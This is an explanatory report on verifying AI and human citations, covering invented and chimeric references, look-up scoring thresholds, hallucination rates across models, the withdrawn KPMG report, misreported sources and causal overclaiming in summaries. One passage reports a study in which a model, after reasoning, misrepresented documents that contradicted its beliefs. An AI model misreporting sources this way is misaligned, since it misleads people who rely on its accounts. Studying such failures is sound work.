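Some references are entirely invented. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The NeurIPS paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. No major database lists such an article.

Some citations combine a false title with a real conference or journal. A paper from 2022 cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the 2021 proceedings of OSDI, a conference on operating systems. Xu and colleagues checked those proceedings and found no such paper. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so a person probably made this error.

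İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, uses the term "chimeric reference" for one that takes some of its details from real publications but doesn't match any of them. One such reference cited a real article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on moral biases in language models as "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" in another journal, *Patterns*. It also changed two authors' first names, so that Cigdem Turan became Ceyda Turan and Nico Andersen became Nora Andersen. Its DOI began with the right prefix for *Patterns*, so nothing about the reference looked wrong.

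A citation can also refer to a real work but get its title slightly wrong. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited "AugMix", a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, so a wrong title does not prove that anyone used a chatbot.

### A look-up, step by step

A person or a program can check a reference in five steps:

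1. Split it into authors, year, title, journal or conference, and identifier.
2. Search for the title in several registries, since none is complete.
3. Compare the closest record with the title, authors and year, and accept the reference if they are similar enough.
4. Open the DOI or other identifier and make sure it leads to the same work.
5. Send whatever remains to a person.

Programs usually turn the third step into a score. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use

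> score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part is scored from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match, and a year that is off by one scores 0.5. A reference is labeled "exists" if its overall score is 0.85 or more, "fabricated" if it is below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. The table applies the formula to a reference that is correct except for the part named.

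| What is wrong | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Year off by one | 0.925 | Existing |
| Year off by five | 0.85 | Existing |
| All authors | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| All authors, and the title is only 70% similar | 0.62 | Unresolved |
| All authors, and the title is only 60% similar | 0.56 | Fabricated |

A wrong year alone never makes a reference fail, so anyone who needs the date has to compare it separately. Chimeric references tend to be labelled "unresolved". When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, 31 of the 32 labelled "existing" were real. Of the 35 labelled "unresolved", 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 15 were real.

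The identifier can reveal an error that a title search misses, but it can also mislead. İlter found 30 references that named real works but gave identifiers belonging to something else. Two chimeric references gave the correct identifier for the paper they distorted. One of them cited the real paper "Self-Refine" with an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who checked only that the link led to a paper would have missed these errors.

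The last step in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) is to search the web, then open the cited volume and look at the cited pages. If a different article is on those pages, the reference is wrong. Finding one there is much better evidence than an empty search result, because a journal's own contents list is complete.

Finding a title online is not always enough to show that a source exists. Google Scholar also creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so an invented title can get an entry once somebody cites it. Bienz and colleagues traced one title to ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. The upload had empty figures, and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs. It appeared on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

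Looking up a reference is much more reliable than asking a chatbot whether it is real. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and on average the models judged only 38% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A result this far below chance suggests that many of the real references looked odd and many of the invalid ones looked ordinary.

### What the threshold trades

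A strict matching threshold catches more invented references but also flags more real ones. Bienz and colleagues accept only an exact match, which leaves 5 to 10 references per paper for a person to check, a manageable number for one paper but not for a whole archive.

Xu and colleagues compare only titles and accept a similarity above 90%, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. They applied this rule to 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at AI and computer security conferences. After they removed errors made in reading the files, 2,530 flagged references remained, which sixteen assistants spent about a month checking. Of these, 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739, fewer than a third, were invalid. The rule also accepts references that list the wrong authors for a real title.

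The threshold for counting a reference as hallucinated can affect the apparent error rate more than the choice of model does. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gave each of 69,557 references from ten models a score out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The share of references counted as hallucinated is 42% with a threshold of 80 and 17% with a threshold of 65.

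The lower threshold seems closer to the truth about whether a work exists. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 of them as real, compared with 8 of 75 references that scored lower. On this evidence, the rates at the higher threshold are too high, though Naser calls them conservative. Even at the higher threshold, a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors passes, because it scores exactly 80.

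### Rates by model, field and prompt

The table shows the share of references that two audits counted as invalid. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science. Naser's audit covered AI, biomedicine, climate science and structural engineering.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, threshold 80 | Naser, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | – | 11% | 9% |
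| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 29% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 57% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | – | – |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% | – | – |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95% | – | – |

These models all date from 2025, and several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been replaced, so the rates are not a guide to current chatbots. A newer model is not always better. GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds.

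The audits also got different results for the two models they share. At Naser's higher threshold, DeepSeek did worse than in the other audit and Llama did better, so the difference can't be due simply to one audit being stricter. The number of references requested probably matters too. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed number, while in Naser's audit GPT-5-mini returned about half as many as most other models. A model that can stop early can leave out doubtful references.

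Bienz and colleagues tried and failed to get GPT-5 in ChatGPT to invent an entire reference, although its references had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. ChatGPT can search the web, which may explain the contrast with the 51% in the table. Xu and colleagues turned on web search in some tests and saw no consistent benefit, but the third-party service they used may not have activated the models' full search tools.

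Both audits found lower rates of invented references in fields with a large online literature. In Naser's audit, the rate at the higher threshold was 27% for AI and 50% for structural engineering. In the other, it averaged 29% for research on language processing and 80% for digital libraries. The rate also rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, as one would expect if models guess at facts that were rare in their training data.

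References are less reliable when the prompt asks for recent work. In Naser's audit, 74% of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work and 55% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. The paper does not explain why both figures are above the overall rate of 42%, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone. Zhao, Tang and Qian found a larger effect when they limited references to a period, typically the last five years. The share they could verify fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Nearly all the references had a year within the period, so the models appeared to have followed the instruction.

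Agreement between models is a useful first filter. Naser found registry matches for 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87% of those that two gave and 96% of those that three or more gave. The filter may favour famous papers, and a real but obscure one could easily fail it.

### How many reach the scientific record

Authors catch some invented references before they publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many remain by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. A search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked those up in Google Scholar.

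Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors, gaps in the registries or faults in the program. The team therefore took the rate of unmatched references up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as invented.

| Archive | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
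| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles in medicine and biology) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend up to August continued and that ordinary errors stayed as common as before. The team considers this conservative because the method allows for spelling errors and accepts any title that several papers cite. It also checks only titles, so it misses references that combine a real title with invented authors. The link with AI is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Across fields on arXiv, the rate of invented references was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44).

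The invented references are spread across many papers, with few in each, and are more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. Many name people who don't seem to exist. The real researchers they name tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The invented references also name men somewhat more often, though the team behind the study calls this evidence only suggestive.

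Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

Smaller audits also found an increase. Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable or reworded cited titles in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences, but found 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread across 13 of 353 papers. In the conferences that Xu and colleagues studied, the share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

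### An audit that mostly counted its own errors

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models could not be traced to any publication. İlter re-examined the data because a reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter withdrew the result in the paper's second version, from November 2026.

The original program read the references from PDF files, and text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program included the next word in the DOI. The resulting DOI did not resolve, so the program recorded it as invented. Of 154 citations classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 were cut short. The program also wrongly extracted pieces of tables and captions as references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

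İlter then traced all 939 supposed phantoms.

| What the "phantom" was | Number |
|---|---|
| A work that an automatic check now confirmed | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a non-academic source, or not checked | 42 |
| A doubtful case that turned out not to be fabricated | 37 |
| Not a reference in the paper at all | 208 |

For the new audit, İlter read the references from the source files used to typeset the papers. This gave 9,281 references from all 50 papers. Of the 9,012 that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated, a rate less than a hundredth of the original figure. The first version flagged none of these 13, and nine were in papers from which it had extracted no references.

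The automatic check remained unreliable even with better data. It marked 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications looked like partial matches to real works. Comparing authors exposed only two of the nine chimeric references, mostly because searching for the altered titles no longer found the right paper. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

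The new figure has weaknesses too. Claude helped prepare the verdicts, no second person checked them independently, and most of them did not involve a separate search. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so a different sample of 50 papers could give a very different rate.

The larger audit is less vulnerable to this kind of error than the 17% figure, because it subtracts a baseline from before chatbots appeared and the 17% figure had none. A program that misreads a steady share of references will do so in both periods, so subtracting the baseline removes most of the error.

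### What a failed look-up means

Registries do not list every real source. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 19 were real works missing from the indexes searched, and 79 were items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses. A search can also fail because a service rejects the request, as happened during the audit with DBLP, an index of computer science papers. A checker should therefore record "not found" and "not checked" separately.

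How much a failed look-up proves also depends on where the reference came from. Suppose that a look-up fails for 95% of invented references and 1% of real ones. If 20% of the references in a chatbot's answer are invented, a failed look-up means a 96% chance that the reference is one of them:

> (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.96

If 0.14% of the references in published papers are invented, the same calculation gives 12%. An editor who can't find one reference in a submitted paper therefore has good reason only to ask the author about it, while a reader who can't find Keller's walking trial after a chatbot cited it has good reason to drop it.

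An accusation of inventing a source can damage a career. Bienz and colleagues suggest that conferences could reject papers with untraceable citations or treat such citations as misconduct. They also suggest asking authors for a DOI or a copy of any work that is hard to find, which would protect those who cite obscure but real sources.

Even a proven error in a citation may be an honest mistake. One survey credited a feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. The name resembles that of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so İlter suspects that software picked up the picture credit.

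### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve their customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, examined the report's 45 references. GPTZero's counts need a closer look because it has a commercial interest in finding such errors. It sells software that detects AI-written text and doubtful references, and the article ends by inviting readers to try it. GPTZero also supplied a widely reported count of invented citations at NeurIPS 2025. Fortune (2026) put that count at hundreds, in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers.

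GPTZero judged that five of KPMG's references accurately pointed to real sources, 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to identify. But it named a likely real source for each of the 28, and marked 12 of those 28 only as "unsure". Most are therefore inaccurate references to real works, not references to works that don't exist. One cites an announcement by the railway company JR East as "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", when the real title is "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance". Academic registries are little help in checking these references, because most of the sources are press releases and company web pages.

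GPTZero says its software catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It also says the false positive rate is higher than the rate of missed errors, because the software flags anything it can't verify online, but the company doesn't give the false positive rate. As the 17% audit showed, a count of flags is hard to interpret without that rate.

Better evidence came from four of the organisations that KPMG had described. *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026) says that the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service all told the *Financial Times* that the report was wrong about their use of AI. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* quotes UBS as calling the information "factually incorrect". KPMG withdrew the report that month and said it was reviewing how it came to be published.

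GPTZero attributes the errors to an AI research tool, partly because the references consistently paraphrase titles. That is plausible, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much it was used. The reference for the UBS example was among the five that GPTZero accepted as real, so checking that it exists would not have exposed the false claim.

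## Checking that a source says what is claimed

A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. To find out, a checker has to locate the passage that bears on the claim and compare the two. Suppose that Keller's paper exists and contains this sentence:

> Among 400 patients with heart failure, readmissions were 37% lower with the walking programme than without it.

A model can misreport the paper in four main ways. It may cite the paper for something the paper doesn't mention, such as cost savings. It may overstate the result by applying it to all hospital patients, or it may reverse the result. It may also credit Keller with another team's finding that the paper only mentions in its introduction. Because that finding appears in the paper, a quick search will seem to confirm the claim.

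### Types of misreported citation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort incorrect citations into nine types. They assembled 1,453 citations, 504 of them correct, and paired each with a passage from the cited paper. They then asked eight models whether each citation was correct and, if not, which type of error it contained. The examples in the table misreport the Keller sentence above. The last column gives the range of F1 scores (1 is perfect) with reasoning turned on.

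| Type of error | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The programme lowered blood pressure | 0.92–0.99 |
| Wrong number | Readmissions were 73% lower | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | Readmissions were no lower with the programme | 0.5–0.75 on average |
| Wrong name or thing | Readmissions were 37% lower with the cycling programme | 0.39–0.55 |
| Too general | Readmissions were 37% lower among hospital patients | 0.28–0.53 |
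| Too specific | Readmissions were 37% lower among men with heart failure | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | Readmissions were 37% lower, and costs fell | 0.19–0.43 |
| Garbled term | "Heart disappointment" for heart failure | 0.26–0.82 |
| Other | – | Near 0 for most models |

The models did best when the passage contained no support for the claim or a number was wrong. They did much worse when the passage supported only part of the claim, or a narrower or broader version of it. They also had trouble with wrong names and garbled terms. In their written reasoning, they tended to correct these errors before judging the citation.

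Some of the low scores come from confusing one type of error with another, which matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether a citation is wrong. For separating correct from incorrect citations, Liu and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 92 to 97 out of 100. Most of these look too high. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect citations. The paper gives the F1 for correct citations as 78 to 86, so the average couldn't be above about 93 even if the F1 for incorrect citations were 100.

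The test is also easier than real checking because the models received the right passage and didn't have to find it in a long paper. People created most of the errors by deliberately altering correct citations, so the mix may differ from what models or authors produce unprompted. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a contest closer to real use. Systems have to decide whether a source directly supports a claim, supports a weaker version of it, is only on the same subject or is irrelevant, and they have to identify the paragraphs that justify the decision.

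Liu and colleagues also found nearly all of these errors in published papers. One review of 220 papers reported how many focus groups researchers had used, with a median of five and a range from 1 to 96. The review team later examined 205 articles that cited the review and found that 50.7% had wrongly cited it as recommending a number. In another case, a fault in the DOI system led thousands of unrelated studies to cite a paper on moth pheromones, for example as a source for the use of organic materials in electronics.

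Models that read whole papers can overestimate how relevant a source is to a topic. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discuss it in any depth, but they also wrongly included 40–79% of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing.

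A model may also misreport a source that contradicts what it treats as true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet accurately reported what such documents said 66.7% of the time when asked directly. When it reasoned step by step first, the share fell to 10.3%, and it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. A model's doubt about a false document can be useful, but someone checking a citation needs to know what the document says. Asking the model for the relevant passage and reading it is therefore safer than asking whether the source supports the claim.

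### How often people make the same errors

Human authors often misreport their sources too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. In this field, a "quotation" is any claim credited to a source, including a paraphrase. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong.

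About half of quotation errors are major, meaning that they seriously misrepresent the source. These affect 8.0% of all quotations. For example, one paper stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the sources it cited didn't mention the syndrome. Minor errors affect another 7.8% of quotations. In one of them, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became "42 patients".

Another category, at 5.3%, is the secondary quotation, where the cited source only repeats a finding from another source. Many researchers count this as an error because readers can't find the original evidence in the cited source and secondary quotations are often wrong. A checker can fix this by following the source's reference to the original study.

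The error rate has stayed level since the 1980s. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put it at 25.4%, but it differs from the new review because of how quotations were counted. Some studies report only how many references they checked, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. The new review adjusts for this, and its method gives 17.0% for the studies in the earlier review. Rates vary widely between studies, and the rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

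### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Researchers now apply both measures to single claims, in a form that *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to a 2023 benchmark called ALCE.

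The table applies them to an invented four-sentence answer. Source A is Keller's paper, B is the trial's register entry, C is a review article and D is a news story.

| Sentence | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's 2019 trial tested a walking programme. | A, B | Both A and B confirm this |
| Readmissions were 37% lower, and costs fell. | A | A gives the 37% but nothing on costs |
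| A second trial had a similar result. | C, D | C confirms this, while D is about walking but mentions no second trial |
| National guidelines now recommend such programmes. | None | – |

Three of the five citations fully support their sentences. A and B support the first sentence, and C supports the third. The other two of the four sentences lack full support.

> citation precision = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%
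>
> citation recall = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Different marking rules can give the same answer quite different scores. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation passes the precision test if it supports some key points of the statement. Under that rule, the citation in the second sentence would count, and precision would rise to 80%. *DEEPRUBRIC* also gives a recall score of zero to any statement that needs a citation and has none. A marker who skipped such statements would leave out the sentence about guidelines and calculate a recall of 67%.

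Precision alone is easy to inflate. If a four-sentence answer cites a source for only one safe sentence, and the source supports it, precision is 100% but recall is 25%. Neither figure measures whether the statements are true.

Published scores for AI research tools vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78–94% on one benchmark and citation quality of at most 65% on another. *Cited but Not Verified* found support for between 24% and 77% of cited facts, but it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so it can count errors for sentences the citation was not meant to support.

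In that study, sources supported a smaller share of the models' cited facts when the models could search more. The share fell from 79% with at most two tool calls to 17% with up to 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers blame information overload for the drop, though longer searches may also have led the models to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

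### HalluHard: a judge that opens the sources

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each opening question, another model asks two follow-up questions, and every question comes with an instruction to cite sources. To save money, the team scored each model on 500 of the 950 conversations, including all 200 on coding.

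For the first three subjects, a program takes five claims from each answer and searches for the sources they cite. Unlike SAFE, it can open web pages and PDFs. It then checks whether the reference is real and correct, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In coding, where answers rarely cite sources, the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and the whole answer fails if it contains even one.

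One claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, failed this check. The model cited the right paper but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

The table shows the average share of hallucinations across the four subjects, and the two kinds of failure for questions about research.

| Model | All subjects | Research: reference failed | Research: content failed |
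|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed most of the failed references, but many claims still lacked support in the source. GPT-5.2's failed references fell by more than three quarters and its failed content by less than a third. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT cited more research papers, so part of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier to read and report. Search did not help everywhere, and Claude's failure rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

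These rates are not comparable with the 16.9% for medical authors, because the questions were about obscure details and the judge makes mistakes. On about 120 claims checked by hand, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Within a conversation, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers.

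The models in HalluHard all have successors, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newer models on a related task in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections of four American clinical guidelines and asked 222 questions. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation that supported it.

Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1% of Claude's claims. Most of its claims were faithful to the guidelines, but its quotations often left out something the reader needed to confirm them. For example, a model could correctly state a drug's dose and the patients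 it is for, but quote only the dose.

### How tools attach sources

A tool can attach citations in three ways. It can have the model add them as it writes, as in the ALCE method, which prompts the model to end each sentence with a document number. It can let the model finish and then look for a source that matches each sentence. Or it can have the model select passages first and write only from those.

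A citation added after a statement is written may not be where the statement came from. Suppose a model writes from memory that readmissions fell by 37%, and a tool then searches for that sentence and links to a news story with the same figure. The match doesn't show that the model got the figure from the story, which may be newer than the model's training data. The search also favours pages that match the sentence, so a reader may never see a page that gives 17%. The story is still evidence for the claim if it is reliable.

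Adding citations during writing doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model can still write a sentence from memory and then cite a document it was given. *Cited but Not Verified* mentions a comparison of the two approaches that found a trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how often the citation is correct.

Research tools that divide the work between several models can also lose track of sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each part of three such tools received with what it passed on. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the part that copies extracts from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of the cases sampled. The part that summarises all the results of a search made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences. These mistakes include missing citations, incomplete citations and unsupported statements.

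About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the model that assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that model's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. The team then instructed this model not to use uncited information and gave it the original extracts instead of another model's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points. The automatic method used to produce these figures agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

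### Pointing to the exact passage

A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find the evidence. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight one detail in an answer and get back only the passages that support it. The system first rewrites the detail to make sense by itself. In an answer about labelling genetically modified food, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. A language model then picks out the supporting words in the sources.

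Checking a fact against only the relevant passages of a source greatly reduces the amount of reading. In a set of summaries where people had marked the evidence by hand, the evidence for one fact averaged 128 characters, while the documents containing it averaged 4,680.

The difficulty is finding the right passage. For long answers to questions, the full sources averaged 4,637 words, not counting common words such as "the", and the passages LAQuer selected averaged 38. In a small check by the researchers, the full sources supported 91% of the facts, but the selected passages supported 60%. For summaries of several news articles, the figures were 92% and 39%. The passages often left out context, such as which court a nominee hoped to join.

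Selecting passages before writing kept the evidence short but had the same weakness. An automatic check found that these passages supported 84% of the facts in the long answers, while the researchers found that they supported 54%. A checker can therefore start with the highlighted passage, but if it doesn't settle the claim, the surrounding paragraph may contain the missing name or condition.

### Quotations and who said them

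The wording of a quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase because a computer can search the source for it. Searching for a run of six to eight unusual words is usually enough. Zhang and colleagues automated this check and allowed for differences in capitalization, symbols and formatting. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

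Their check also accepts quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, and a person should look at these more closely. If a paper says "The programme reduced readmissions in men but not in women", the quotation "The programme reduced readmissions in ... women" uses only the paper's words, in the right order, but reverses its finding about women.

An exact search can also miss a genuine quotation if the quotation is a translation or the search doesn't cover the full text. When Al Kalbani and colleagues searched for "Spanish plume", Google Scholar returned 183 results and Web of Science 11, because Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. The journal *Weather* provides its articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a text search finds nothing in them.

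Finding a quotation in a source doesn't show who said it. Keller's paper might quote a critic who calls walking programmes a waste of nurses' time, and a model could attribute the remark to Keller. The checker has to read back to where the quotation begins and see who is speaking. For a famous saying, the best evidence is a dated original, such as a book, a recording or the transcript of a speech. Quotation websites often give no source and may have copied one another.

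Models are poor at naming the author of a quotation from memory. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for about 25–27% of the quotations in one set and 21–23% in the other. Several models were right less than 10% of the time. The models could not search the web, and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could, so current chatbots with search probably do better.

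In a set with equal numbers of quotations from Black and White men and women, GPT-5.1 and Claude were correct roughly ten percentage points more often for White men than for any other group. The researchers had matched the people quoted for fame by the number of Google results for their names. That number is only a rough guide to how often a quotation appears in training data, so differences in exposure may explain part of the gap.

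Models also left authors out. When asked only to summarise the context of a quotation, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. When the prompt included the quotation with its author's name, the model failed to name the right author in only 4–5% of cases for each of the four groups in this set. In the other set, of White, Black, Asian and Latino authors, the rate ranged from 4% for White authors to 12% for Asian authors. Including the source in the prompt therefore helps much more than relying on the model's recall.

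Some quotations are attributed to people who don't exist. In June 2026, Techdirt republished a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reporting that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months. After the EFF tried to contact the site, the site quoted an invented executive director as well. The EFF suspects the site used AI but has not confirmed it. Searching for the words of such a quotation will find only the article and any copies of it, so a checker should look for the speaker on the organisation's staff page or ask its press office.

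## Checking causal claims

"The programme cut readmissions by 37%" and "readmissions were 37% lower with the programme" contain the same number, but only the first is a causal claim. Checking it means finding out why readmissions differed between the two groups of patients, and a matching sentence in a source may not be enough to establish that.

### What "cut" adds to "lower"

Suppose again that 38 of 200 patients with Keller's walking programme went back to hospital, and 60 of 200 without it. The rate was 37% lower in the group with the programme. Saying that the programme "cut" the rate by 37% also implies that about 60 of the 200 walkers would have gone back to hospital if they had not joined. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it from the other 200 patients. This works only if the two groups would have fared about equally well without the programme.

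In the following invented example, they would not have.

| Patients | Readmitted with the programme | Readmitted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter | 12 of 150 (8%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Frail | 26 of 50 (52%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| All | 38 of 200 (19%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The programme made no difference to fitter patients or to frail ones. Readmissions were still 37% lower overall among patients who joined, because three quarters of them were fitter, compared with half of those who didn't join. Frailty is a confounder here, meaning something that affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

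A confounder can make a harmful treatment look helpful, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old.

The distinction matters most to someone making a decision. A hospital that introduced the programme because of the bottom row of the table would spend money without reducing readmissions.

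### From "associated with" to "reduces"

In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) sort the conclusions of medical papers into levels by the strength of their wording. The last column applies these levels to the walking programme.

| Level | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Associated with, linked with, predictor | The programme was associated with 37% fewer readmissions |
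| Conditional causal | May, might, appears to, probably | The programme may reduce readmissions by 37% |
| Causal | Increases, leads to, effective in | The programme reduces readmissions by 37% |

A summary can turn an association into a causal claim while keeping the figure correct. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example. In an abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk".

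Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a general statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for an accurate summary of each one, 93 of the summaries had a broad conclusion. Across three prompts, the share with a broad conclusion was 26–73 percentage points higher in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B than in the originals. For the Claude models, the change ranged from a 1-point fall to a 20-point rise.

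The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. They were also nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in expert-written summaries of the same articles.

These figures include more than causal overclaiming. For example, DeepSeek changed "bariatric surgery was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which counted as broader although it added no causal claim. All ten models now have successors. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up that included ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, suggests that models may overuse sweeping statements because they overrate how credible such statements are.

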